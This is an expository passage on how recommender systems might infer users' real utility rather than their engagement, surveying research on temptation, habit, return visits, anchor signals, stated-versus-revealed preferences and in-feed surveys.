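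Someone with consistent preferences has no reason to pay for a feature that limits their phone use, because they could just put the phone down. The effect hardly faded over the 12 weeks, which suggests that participants weren't setting limits only to please the researchers or because the feature was new. However, the surveys walked participants through setting limits to match their ideal use, and the researchers expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone.

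A second treatment tested for habit, which the crisps model omits. For three weeks, a random quarter of participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use. They cut 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Using the apps less made it easier to keep using them less. After the payments ended, these participants still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

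Habit makes self-control problems worse over time, because giving in one day strengthens the urge the next. Allcott and colleagues used an economic model of both effects to estimate that, without self-control problems, people would use the six apps for 48 fewer minutes a day, a drop of 31%. This estimate is less certain than the 22 minutes they measured directly, because it relies on assumptions about long-run demand and habits.

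The average also hides large differences between people. In the baseline survey, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A platform that assumed everyone was overusing it would be wrong about many of its users.

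People can overuse the apps and still be better off with them than without them. The policy paper puts the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American social media users, while estimates of the benefit from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Similarly, the user in the third row of the table wastes four items' worth of time but is still better off overall.

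### Do users see it coming?

The phone experiment also had participants predict how much they would use the apps over the next three weeks, with a cash reward for accuracy. Those who received neither treatment underestimated their use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. That is close to what the crisps model assumes, although the survey had just reminded them of their recent use.

Short videos, which took off after the experiment ended, may be harder to plan for. *Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2026) suggests that this is because they are short. Suppose that each minute of viewing is worth −1 to a user, but that each of the next two minutes always seems 3 better than it is. A one-minute clip then seems worth −1 + 3 = 2, so the user watches it, intending to stop soon. When it ends, the next two minutes are just as tempting, so the user keeps watching. A ten-minute video seems worth −10 + 2 × 3 = −4,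 so the same user never starts it.

Bao tested the idea on 11,512 American users of an app that sells drama in one-minute episodes. After some free episodes, viewers pay with tokens. A $4.99 pack unlocks about 8 episodes at 62 cents each, and a $29.99 pack about 82 at 37 cents each. Anyone who plans to watch the whole series should buy the big pack, so the pack a viewer chooses suggests how much they plan to watch. By this measure, paying users watched 82.1% more than they intended, and temptation lasted 11.2 minutes on average, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026).

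A cautious viewer might also buy a small pack to find out whether the show is any good. To allow for this, Bao calculated how much buyers would have saved if their first $4.99 pack at each stage of the series had been a $9.99 one. They would have saved an average of $0.20 to $2.62 between episodes 40 and 70, and lost money on average at every other stage. Caution could therefore explain many of the early small purchases, but it is a less convincing explanation for people who were still buying eight episodes at a time after watching forty.

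In the crisps model, people stop coming once a visit is no longer worth it, so the platform eventually gets a warning. Bao's model assumes instead that users don't foresee their lapses at all. Users who always expect to stop after the next few clips would keep coming back even if their visits left them worse off, and the platform would see no sign of this in its engagement figures.

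## Estimating utility from behaviour

A platform's logs don't record utility, so a system that ranks by utility has to infer it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour is enough on its own. They describe a person as a set of wants plus a "planner", which turns the wants into actions. Even an observer who can predict every action can't work out which wants and planner produced them.

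If a cook watches clips of shouting chefs every night, three explanations fit his viewing equally well. He may enjoy the clips and be good at picking what he enjoys. He may hate them and always pick what he hates. Or he may have no preference and watch by reflex.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reveal what he wants. "He wants whatever he does" is simpler than any realistic account of human wants and biases, but the platform learns nothing from it. A realistic account also becomes barely more complicated if it is reversed, so that the person has the opposite wants and acts against them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to make an assumption about how wants lead to actions, because this can't be inferred from the data. People make such assumptions all the time, for example when they agree that a friend is acting against his own interests.

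Researchers have built recommenders on several assumptions of this kind: that pressing a certain button has a known meaning, that good content keeps people coming back for longer than tempting content does, and that people think harder when they rate an item than when they choose it.

### Anchor variables

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, studied Twitter notifications, such as an alert that three people had liked a post. They call utility "value" and treat it as a hidden yes-or-no variable V for each notification. Their ideal ranking score is P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user valued the notification given everything the user did with it.

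"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" estimates utility from users' behaviour with the help of an anchor, which is one behaviour whose meaning is taken as known. The paper uses the "See less often" button as its anchor and assumes that nobody presses it on a notification they value. It does not use likes because people also like posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

An anchor has to meet three conditions:

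1. Whatever else the user did, the chance of pressing the button depends on whether they valued the notification.
2. Pressing it doesn't lead to other behaviour. This is reasonable for something people usually do last.
3. A press is equally strong evidence whether or not the user looked at the post first.

The calculation also needs an estimate of how often users value the notifications they click. To get one, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users click on 4% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones. The click rate for unvalued notifications is then 4%. These make up half of the chosen group, so they account for 2 of its 10 percentage points, and valued notifications account for the other 8. So 80%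 of clicks in the chosen group are on valued notifications.

Now suppose that users press "See less often" after 0.2% of these clicks. By assumption, they only press it on the 20% of clicked notifications that they didn't value, so they press it on 1% of those. Each press therefore indicates about 100 unvalued notifications. If 7 out of 10,000 replies come with a press, about 700 of the replies were to unvalued posts, so there is a 93% chance that a user who replied to a post valued it. The same arithmetic works for likes, reposts and every other action in the log.

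Milli and colleagues fitted their model to three days of data from Twitter. Before seeing any behaviour, it gives each notification a 50% chance of being valued. These are some of its estimates after a single behaviour, next to those from an earlier version:

| Behaviour | Final model | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Watch a video | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Reply | 0.93 | 0.57 |
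| Like | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Repost | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Linger for over 20 seconds | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Quote | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The earlier version did not account for people often clicking on a notification to see what it is before pressing "See less often", so it counted clicking and watching as signs that the user *didn't* value the post. The researchers noticed that this made no sense and added the missing link. The correction was sensible, but it shows how much the results depend on the modeller's assumptions about how people use the app.

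Unlike a weighted sum, the model can interpret combinations of behaviours. If a user opens the app from a notification on their phone's home screen and then stays a long time, the probability that they valued the notification is 0.91. If they were already in the app when they clicked and stayed just as long, the probability is only 0.64, because they might have stayed anyway.

The figure for replies is doubtful because the calculation assumes that people who dislike a post are equally likely to press the button whether or not they reply. Someone who is arguing may not want fewer posts to argue with. If so, few angry replies come with a press, and the model wrongly counts them as signs of utility. X's later trouble with rage bait suggests that this risk is real.

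Milli and colleagues acknowledge a different problem with the estimate for clicks. If the algorithm was built to attract clicks, its notifications will get more clicks than random ones even if users value them no more, and the method will count the extra clicks as utility. The estimate also depends on how many random notifications users are assumed to value. In the invented example, if users had valued one in ten of them rather than none, the same clicks would have been 87.5% likely to show utility rather than 80%.

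An anchor also can't detect temptation when users don't object at the time, like a guest who keeps eating crisps without asking the host to take the bowl away.

Milli and colleagues mainly checked that the estimates were in a believable order, with a like counting for more than a click. They deliberately reported no engagement results, because engagement can't validate a measure that is meant to differ from it. They suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers, and tracking whether more users complain or leave once a platform uses the estimates to rank content.

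### Lasting and fading reasons to return

In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta look at when people come back, rather than at what they do during a visit. They assume that a session can bring a user back through temptation, which has a strong effect that fades quickly, or through utility, which has a weaker effect that lasts.

They model this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use similar models for aftershocks. A user's expected rate of visits at time t is:

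rate(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t−t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t−t′))]

The sum runs over all past visits, each at a time t′. The constant μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of past visits. Each past visit triggers an average of α₁ extra visits through temptation and α₂ through utility. The temptation effect fades at rate β₁, which is larger than β₂, the rate at which the utility effect fades.

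Suppose that time is in days and that β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, as in the paper's simulations. A session of ramen clips has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a session of cookery lessons has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. Each directly triggers half an extra visit on average, so a platform that only counted visits would rate them equally. But they raise the visit rate at different times:

| Time since the session | Ramen clips (extra visits per day) | Cookery lessons (extra visits per day) |
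|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The values of α₁ and α₂ depend on what the user saw. The platform represents each session by the average of its items' embeddings, and each user by two embeddings, one for temptation and one for utility. To get α₁ and α₂, it takes the dot products of the session's embedding with these two and rescales them to lie between 0 and 0.5. It then searches for the user embeddings, fading speeds and base rate that make the observed visit times most probable. Finally, it ranks items by the utility embedding alone.

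Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects if they fade at different speeds and the sessions are varied enough. The proof also requires that what a user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before. Real feeds break this condition, because they change in response to each visit.

The tests used only simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. Ranking by estimated utility achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation, while ranking by engagement achieved little more than half of that, even when temptation and utility conflicted only slightly. When the effects of temptation and utility faded at the same speed, the method couldn't tell them apart.

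It also needed a lot of data. One test used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions, all from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. The paper suggests pooling data from users who behave alike, but this assumes they share the same tastes and temptations.

### Does coming back show benefit?

The proof shows that the system can find a slow effect and a fast one, but calling the slow one "utility" is an extra assumption. Agarwal and colleagues defend it by arguing that returning to a platform over the long run is more likely to be a conscious decision than watching the next clip. They also cite evidence that utility and long-term retention tend to go together. They expect the model to give better information than engagement does when averaged over many users, not to be exactly right.

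Platforms have commercial reasons to favour this assumption. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), which reports a live experiment with 24 million users, says sustained engagement usually drives more growth and revenue than short-term interactions. That would be true whether people came back because the platform was useful or because they couldn't stop.

Habit is a problem for the model because it also lasts. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who were temporarily paid to cut down their use were still using their phones less weeks after the payments ended, although the experiment measured minutes rather than visits. If short clips form stronger habits than cookery lessons, the return-visit method could estimate a higher utility for the clips. People in the experiment also took little account of habit formation, which weakens the argument that coming back is a considered decision.

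Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model. According to a Brookings policy brief (2026), the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. If a platform is addictive, its most loyal users may include some of those it harms most.

One might try to add addiction to the model and estimate it from the logs. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, using two short-video datasets, one covering 10,000 volunteers and about a million interactions. They borrowed an economic theory in which past consumption of an addictive good makes people want more of it now. In both datasets, the more people had already watched in a session, the more they seemed to value additional viewing. Shopping data showed almost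 no such pattern.

Xu and colleagues calculate the "utility" of a video by adding the predicted chance of a click to the share of the video that the user watched. Their result therefore shows that engagement leads to more engagement, which could be a sign of addiction or of a recommender getting better at finding videos the user likes. It can't show whether users benefited from watching.

People may also come back because everyone else is there. In experiments with college students, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found that TikTok and Instagram benefit their users by the standard economic measure, which takes other people's use as given (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2025). When the researchers also counted the harm to people who don't use the platforms, the overall effect was negative. Many active users would have preferred a world without the platform. A summary of an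 earlier version, with the same title, reports that students without accounts would have paid $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for them to leave Instagram.

A student whose friends are all on TikTok is right to keep opening it, because being the only one who has left would be worse. Their continued use can show that they are better off using TikTok than staying away while their friends use it, but not that the platform makes its users better off.

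This matters less when a platform is only comparing items. If a student opens the app every day because her friends use it, that constant pull becomes part of μ, and the model can still estimate which sessions make her more likely than usual to return. The comparison would be wrong if some items strengthened the pull, such as posts about a party that everyone else has heard of.

People can also stay away from a service that serves them well. A cook who finds the perfect broth recipe may not need the app again until the weekend. The Hawkes model can't represent this, because in it a session can only make further visits more likely. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, use a model in which consumption also uses up interest:

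new visit rate = old visit rate × (1 − α + βz)

Here α is the natural decline in visits, β is the quality of the recommendation, and z is the user's remaining interest, from 0 to 1. These symbols have different meanings in the Hawkes model. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.3. A recommendation then raises the visit rate by 10% when the user has full interest, but the same recommendation is followed by a 5% fall when interest is half that. A method that inferred utility from returns would score the item well in the first case and badly in the second.

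In Saig and Rosenfeld's model, breaks let interest recover, so a well-timed break can increase use in the long run. But their aim is to maximise long-term engagement, so their work doesn't show whether the extra visits are good for users.

A visit a week later is probably better evidence of utility than another minute of watching, especially if the user could easily have gone elsewhere. Return visits are the weakest evidence on platforms that are habit-forming or hard to leave because users' friends are there, and engagement is also least reliable on those platforms. Platforms can survey users about returning, but the answers are stated preferences rather than behaviour.

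### Comparing ratings with choices

Anwar and colleagues model each item as having two qualities, enrichment and temptation, and use data on choices and ratings. Each kind of data depends on a weighted mix of the two qualities. The identifying assumption is that enrichment has a larger weight in ratings than in choices, because people usually think more when they rate something than when they pick it.

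Suppose that enrichment has a weight of 0.3 in a user's choices, which leaves 0.7 for temptation, and that the user has these options for the evening:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Drama | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Clip | 3 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Something off the platform | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user ignores it and does something else, which gives an enrichment of 1. If it recommends only the clip, the user watches it and gets 3. If it recommends only the drama, the user watches it and gets 6, so the drama is the best recommendation. Ranking by enrichment alone would put the documentary first, which would benefit this user less than recommending the clip.

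Showing all three is no better than showing the clip alone, because the user picks the clip. If the alternative were revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1, its choice score would be 3.4. All three items would have higher choice scores, so the platform should recommend nothing.

A platform doesn't know what else is available on a given night, so it has to work with averages. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, each time, the item with the highest expected enrichment:

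P(user picks it) × its enrichment + P(user doesn't) × average enrichment of the alternatives

The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which alternative the user has at that moment. Suppose the alternatives' choice scores follow a bell curve centred on 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and their average enrichment is 1. The drama then has an expected enrichment of 4.9, against 3.0 for the clip and 2.7 for the documentary. If the standard deviation is 4 instead, the user has nothing tempting to do on more evenings, and the documentary has an expected enrichment of 4.0, against 3.9 for the drama.

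To use this rule, the platform must estimate enrichment and temptation. Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.8 in the user's ratings. The documentary's rating score is then 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, and its choice score is 3.8. If the platform knew both scores and both weights, it could solve two equations to recover the documentary's enrichment of 8 and temptation of 2. In practice, a choice shows only which option scored highest, so the system estimates all these values together from many users' ratings and choices. It also needs to know how enriching the alternatives are on average, which the researchers suggest measuring with short surveys.

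The main weakness is that the platform has to assume the weights. If it wrongly assumed that ratings reflect only enrichment, it would estimate the documentary's enrichment at 6.8 instead of 8. One user's ratings and choices would not reveal the mistake, because the wrong weights would fit them equally well with a different temptation score. People also rate only what they have consumed, so the least tempting items will tend to have the fewest ratings.

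Anwar and colleagues first tested the system on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. It produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone, even when it had to estimate the users' tastes from data. When the alternatives off the platform were worse than the platform's items, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings, because it at least kept users away from those alternatives.

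They then used the public dataset from MovieLens, a film-rating site, which contains 32 million ratings of about 87,500 films by some 201,000 users. The dataset doesn't record which films people were offered or which they chose, so the researchers simulated both. They took a sample of users and films and treated each rating as a choice, ordered by timestamp. They counted a rating of a film outside the sample as choosing an outside option. They filled in the missing recommendations with the output of a standard ratings-based recommender.

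They also assumed that temptation has no effect on MovieLens ratings, so that a rating measures enrichment directly. They used all this to estimate how tempting each film was to each user, then simulated 50 further rounds of viewing. Their system gave the average user more enrichment than either a ratings-based or a click-based recommender.

The test used real films and ratings but simulated the viewing, using the same model of temptation that the system relies on, although the paper describes it as a test on "consumption of real items by real users". The researchers treated their estimates as the truth about each user, so the test couldn't reveal whether the estimates were wrong. It shows that the method can beat ordinary rankings if people choose films as the model assumes.

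## How far stated and revealed preferences diverge

Anwar and colleagues' method assumes that ratings differ from choices because temptation influences choices more than ratings. The two could also differ because people answer questions badly. Researchers have compared what people say they want with what they do, or with what platforms show them, on Twitter, in a mock feed and in a news app.

### What Twitter showed and what its users wanted

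Twitter users choose whom to follow, so an angry feed may simply reflect their choices. To separate the effect of those choices from the algorithm's effect, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for each of 806 American users. The study ran in February 2023, before Twitter became X, with its hypotheses and analysis plan registered in advance.

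A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, covering the page so they couldn't see the tweets yet. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed (the chronological feed). Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. One question was whether they wanted "to be shown tweets like" the one in front of them, and they could answer yes, no or indifferent. Some people took part up to four times, and there were 1,730 responses in total.

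That question matters because the chronological feed controls only for which accounts people follow. If the algorithm picks the angriest tweets from those accounts, users may prefer those tweets but have had no way to ask for them.

Readers judged that 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. They saw hostility towards the opposing political side in 44%, compared with 37%. After reading the tweets the algorithm chose, people felt worse about their political opponents. They also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but slightly happier. The researchers had expected more happiness and less anger, on the theory that platforms keep the versions of a feed that people come back to.

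The preprint of the study, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), has the same title and breaks down what people said they wanted:

| | Chronological feed | Algorithm's feed |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: wanted | 63% | 65% |
| All tweets: unwanted | 13% | 13% |
| Political tweets: wanted | 60% | 56% |
| Political tweets: unwanted | 16% | 22% |

Twitter users said they wanted most of the tweets the algorithm picked, even the political ones. But by their account, it did barely better than a list of the latest tweets, and on politics it did worse. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological feed, so the algorithm's advantage is much clearer in time spent than in users' answers.

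The audit compared participants' answers with what the algorithm chose for them. It didn't record what they clicked, so it gives only indirect evidence of their revealed preferences. The algorithm may have picked unwanted political tweets because it wrongly predicted that these users would engage with them.

Twitter's algorithm may also have based its choices on more than engagement. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, accounted for 1,387 of the roughly 17,300 places in the algorithm's feeds, compared with 151 in the chronological ones. During the study, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter was artificially boosting Musk's tweets, which Musk denied.

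The two feeds also draw on different posts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that X's algorithm adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Comparing the feeds therefore measures the whole effect of switching between them and can't isolate the effect of ranking. In the long run the algorithm also affects the chronological feed, because people follow accounts it has shown them and authors learn to write what it promotes.

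### Ranking the tweets by users' answers

Milli and colleagues then worked out what a feed based on stated preferences would have contained. From each person's twenty or so tweets, they kept the ten that the person said they most wanted, breaking ties at random. In a second version, they broke ties by ranking the less hostile tweet first.

The table shows how each feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures how much chronological feeds varied from person to person.

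| Outcome | Twitter's algorithm | Ranked by answers | Ranked by answers, ties broken by hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| How much the reader wanted the tweets | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

The last row was expected, because the researchers ranked the tweets by those same answers. The other rows show that ranking by answers removed most of the anger and hostility that the algorithm had added, but didn't bring them below the level of the chronological feed. About half of the candidate tweets had come from the algorithm's feed.

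Feeds ranked by users' answers were less hostile because they contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. They contained about as many attacks on the other side, but fewer tweets from that side. Twitter's algorithm, by contrast, raised the right-leaning share of political tweets from 8% to 16% for left-leaning users. For right-leaning users, the left-leaning share was 21% with or without the algorithm.

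Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets largely avoided this problem. It made the feed less hostile than the chronological one without showing people more from their own side, and they wanted the tweets as much as they did without the tie-break. Ties were common because users could only answer yes, no or indifferent. If someone wants 13 of 20 tweets and the feed shows ten, the platform can leave out the three most hostile and still show only tweets they want. But the researchers chose the goal of reducing hostility themselves, without asking users whether they wanted less of it overall.

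The re-ranking wasn't part of the registered plan, and nobody scrolled through the resulting feeds. The researchers calculated the feeds' effects from answers people had already given about each tweet. The sample was also younger than Twitter users overall, and 77% of it leaned left.

### One minute and ten coins

Unlike the Twitter audit, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) recorded what the same people said and did. The participants, American social media users aged 18 to 24, each had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, with instructions to react naturally and instinctively. Four posts came from high-quality sources: a reliable news outlet, a fact-checker and two science pages. The other four came from an unreliable outlet, a conspiracy page and two highly partisan pages,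 one for each party.

Participants then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among the posts according to how much they wanted similar ones in their ideal news feed. They gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources, but they hadn't engaged with those sources significantly more while scrolling.

The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers wanted to interview people about it and so dropped four who showed none, leaving 20 participants. To count as having a gap, a person had to engage with low-quality news after giving it at most one coin. Ten coins spread over eight posts is an average of 1.25 each, so if the researchers applied this limit to each type of post separately, someone who liked all eight types about equally could have qualified.

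The set-up also makes a gap likely, because a timer and an instruction to react instinctively encourage impulsive responses, while a question about an ideal feed encourages reflection. The result shows that young people can respond differently to similar posts under these two conditions, but not how often they do so in ordinary scrolling.

In the interviews, each of the 20 participants built a feed for an imagined person: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They discussed which values should guide that person's feed, then chose and ordered posts from a set of 15. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a feed that ranked the same posts by their Facebook engagement. The researchers measured similarity using rank-biased overlap, which compares two ranked lists and gives the top places more weight.

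The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than random selections from the same posts did. Because random selection ignores engagement, participants must have tended to move the most engaging posts down or leave them out. Many cited accuracy and balance as reasons for their choices, and most found their own feed more satisfying than the engagement ranking.

This comparison doesn't show how one person's stated preferences differ from that person's own behaviour, though, because the participants were choosing for somebody else and the engagement ranking reflected the reactions of Facebook users in general. A real platform would have personalised the ranking.

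### Would people ask for an echo chamber?

A common objection to ranking by stated preference is that people will ask to hear only from their own side. The Twitter re-ranking supports this objection, but Kim and colleagues concluded the opposite from their interviews, because the participants' feeds mixed the two political sides about as much as the engagement ranking did.

The difference may be partly due to what each study asked. The Twitter users judged one tweet at a time, while the interviewees arranged a whole feed. A person can sincerely want to hear from both sides and still say no to each tweet from the other side. One interviewee placed a Fox News post next to a CNN post so that the reader wouldn't keep getting one kind of content, a wish that people can't express by answering questions about single posts.

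The studies also differed in the posts people saw. Kim and colleagues deliberately included both sides among their 15 posts, so most selections would be fairly mixed. The Twitter users judged posts from their own feeds, about half of which the algorithm had selected for predicted engagement. Milli and colleagues suggest that people might welcome civil posts from their opponents, but that such posts may have been rare in the sample.

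The interviewees were also choosing for an imagined person while explaining their reasons to a researcher, and both conditions make balance an attractive answer. With only 20 participants, six of them independents, the interviews are weak evidence about what most people would choose for themselves. The Twitter result is a better guide to what would happen if a platform asked users about individual posts, but the interviews suggest that the platform should also ask about the feed as a whole.

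Politics may be a special case. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement increased exposure to posts from people of the user's own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. The difference may arise because people favour their own race or religion partly by reflex and don't endorse this when they think about it, but do endorse favouring their own political side.

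Ranking by engagement can also produce one-sided reading. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), people read personalised lists of news, and their clicks and highlights changed what later participants saw. This feedback loop made reading more polarised and ideologically extreme. The experiment didn't test whether opinions changed. Guess and colleagues tested whether Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms affected users' hostility to the other side, and found no significant change within three months. Changing what people see may therefore have little effect on how they feel about their opponents, at least over that period.

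### Stated interests in a news app

Many apps ask new users to pick topics that interest them. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) compared those choices with six months of clicks in a mobile news app. For 77% of the 698 users with data on both, the category they read most was among their stated interests.

Much of that agreement would happen by chance. When Park paired each user with somebody else's stated interests, 62% still matched. When he drew the interests at random, favoring popular categories, 55% matched. A single category attracted 69% of all clicks, so many users would match just because they had ticked it.

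Park also measured how much each user's stated interests overlapped with the three categories they read most. Suppose a user ticks politics, science, sport and food, but mostly reads politics, crime and celebrity news. If they read politics most, the simple measure counts them as a match. But the two lists share only one of six different categories, so the overlap (the Jaccard index) is 1/6, or 0.17. The average across users was 0.23, compared with 0.16 when stated interests were shuffled among users.

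The app also stores how much weight each user gives to each category. Park compared these weights with the user's clicks using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the two have no category in common. The average was 0.45 for categories and only 0.08 for publishers, though a low figure is to be expected with so many publishers.

Some of this mismatch comes from too little data. A user who ticks five categories and opens two articles, both from one of the five, scores 1/5, even though both clicks matched a stated interest. Users with at least ten clicks had a higher average overlap, 0.31.

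The clicks are also an imperfect record of what people wanted. About 65% came from headline sections, where people may open a story because it is prominent. Stated interests and behaviour were closer when people went looking for a subject. The category they read most had a weight of 0.195 in their profile when they opened articles from a category tab, compared with 0.122 when they clicked on headlines.

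Park had data from only one app, and a click shows that somebody opened an article, not that they read it. He also had only the latest version of each profile. Some users may have edited their interests to match what they were already reading, which would make the agreement look stronger than it was.

### When the answers are at fault

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than answers. People may say what makes them look good or what they think the researcher wants to hear, and their answers often fail to predict what they do. If these faults explain the gap, a platform would be wrong to treat answers as the user's real wants. How much each study can say about this depends on what it compared:

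| Study | What people said | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Whether they wanted tweets like each one | Tweets that the algorithm picked for them |
| Kim and colleagues, survey | How many coins each type of post deserved | Their engagement with other posts of those types |
| Kim and colleagues, interviews | Which feed would suit an imagined person | A ranking by Facebook users' engagement |
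| Park | Which news categories interested them | The categories of the articles they opened |

A general habit of giving flattering answers can't explain the difference between the two Twitter feeds, because the same people answered the same question about both, with the tweets mixed together. Embarrassment about angry tweets in particular could explain it, since users who enjoyed political fights but didn't like to admit it would reject more of the algorithm's political tweets. However, the feed ranked by users' answers had about as many attacks on their opponents as the algorithm's, so many users were willing to say they wanted those. This is evidence against the embarrassment explanation, though users may not have been embarrassed to want such attacks.

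To discourage flattering answers, Kim and colleagues didn't label any posts as divisive or low-quality, and they had the interviewees choose for somebody else. But when people are asked what another person should see, they may answer with their principles about good feeds, which can differ from what they want to read themselves. The researchers also checked that people's coins agreed better with the feeds they built than with the engagement ranking. This shows that their answers were fairly consistent, but a consistent wish to seem responsible would have the same effect.

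The news app's users had less reason to impress anyone, since they were setting up their own app and not answering a researcher, but their answers were vaguer. A user who ticks "sport" may care about only one football club. The Twitter audit reduced this problem by asking about particular tweets, though "tweets like" a given tweet could still mean tweets with the same topic, author or tone.

People may have predicted their own preferences poorly with the coins and the app's categories, because they were asked about posts and articles they hadn't seen yet. This is less of a problem in the Twitter audit, where people had just read each tweet. But people's forecasts about themselves were fairly accurate in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment.

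An answer can also fail to predict what a person does and still be right about what they want. If a party guest says he wants no more crisps and then finishes the bowl, his answer was a poor guide to what he would eat, but it still gave the host a good reason to move the bowl away from him. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that X users' likes and reposts fitted their stated values much better than their replies did. This is some evidence that people's answers are meaningful, since meaningless answers shouldn't match deliberate actions, such as likes and reposts, better than heated replies.

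None of these comparisons records both a person's answer about an item and the same person's behaviour towards it. A study that did could show whether the people who say they don't want to see an angry tweet are the same people who reply to it.

Some people know what kind of content they want but can't tell which posts provide it. Two of Kim and colleagues' interviewees set out to build trustworthy, educational feeds, but knew little about American politics or which news outlets were reliable. They ended up favouring the same attention-grabbing posts as the engagement ranking. Asking them to judge posts one by one would have produced much the same feed, but if they had told the platform they wanted reliable news, it could have checked the sources for them.

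## Survey answers inside production ranking

The Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study judged about twenty tweets each, but a platform can't ask people about everything in their feeds without driving them away. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the Chinese video app Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, which works out to less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

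Platforms can still use these answers to rank everybody's feed. They ask a random sample of users a question, correct for who chooses to answer, and train a proxy model to predict how any user would answer about any item. They then add this prediction to the ranking score, alongside the predictions for clicks and likes. At a workshop described in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), five of the seven platforms represented said they already used surveys this way.

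### A question after the video

YouTube turned to surveys after clicks and viewing time had both proved misleading. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) gives the example of a tennis fan who clicks on what looks like footage of a Wimbledon match and gets someone in a bedroom talking about it. YouTube began to count viewing time in 2012 to stop rewarding such clicks, and views immediately fell by 20%. But viewing time also includes nights when people stay up watching random videos. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five.

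A random survey has an advantage over likes and reports, which come mostly from a small minority of users, some of whom press the buttons strategically. The timing of the question affects what the platform learns. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of it. Those viewers know what they are judging, but the survey misses videos that people swipe away immediately. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes surveys at Meta that appear at random after any video, including skipped ones.

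### Correcting for who answers

Surveying users at random doesn't produce a random sample of answers, because most people ignore the question. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues found in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020) that users of a large Google recommender answered about 2% of surveys, and that higher response rates went with higher ratings. A model trained on the raw answers would therefore overestimate how satisfied the users who didn't answer are.

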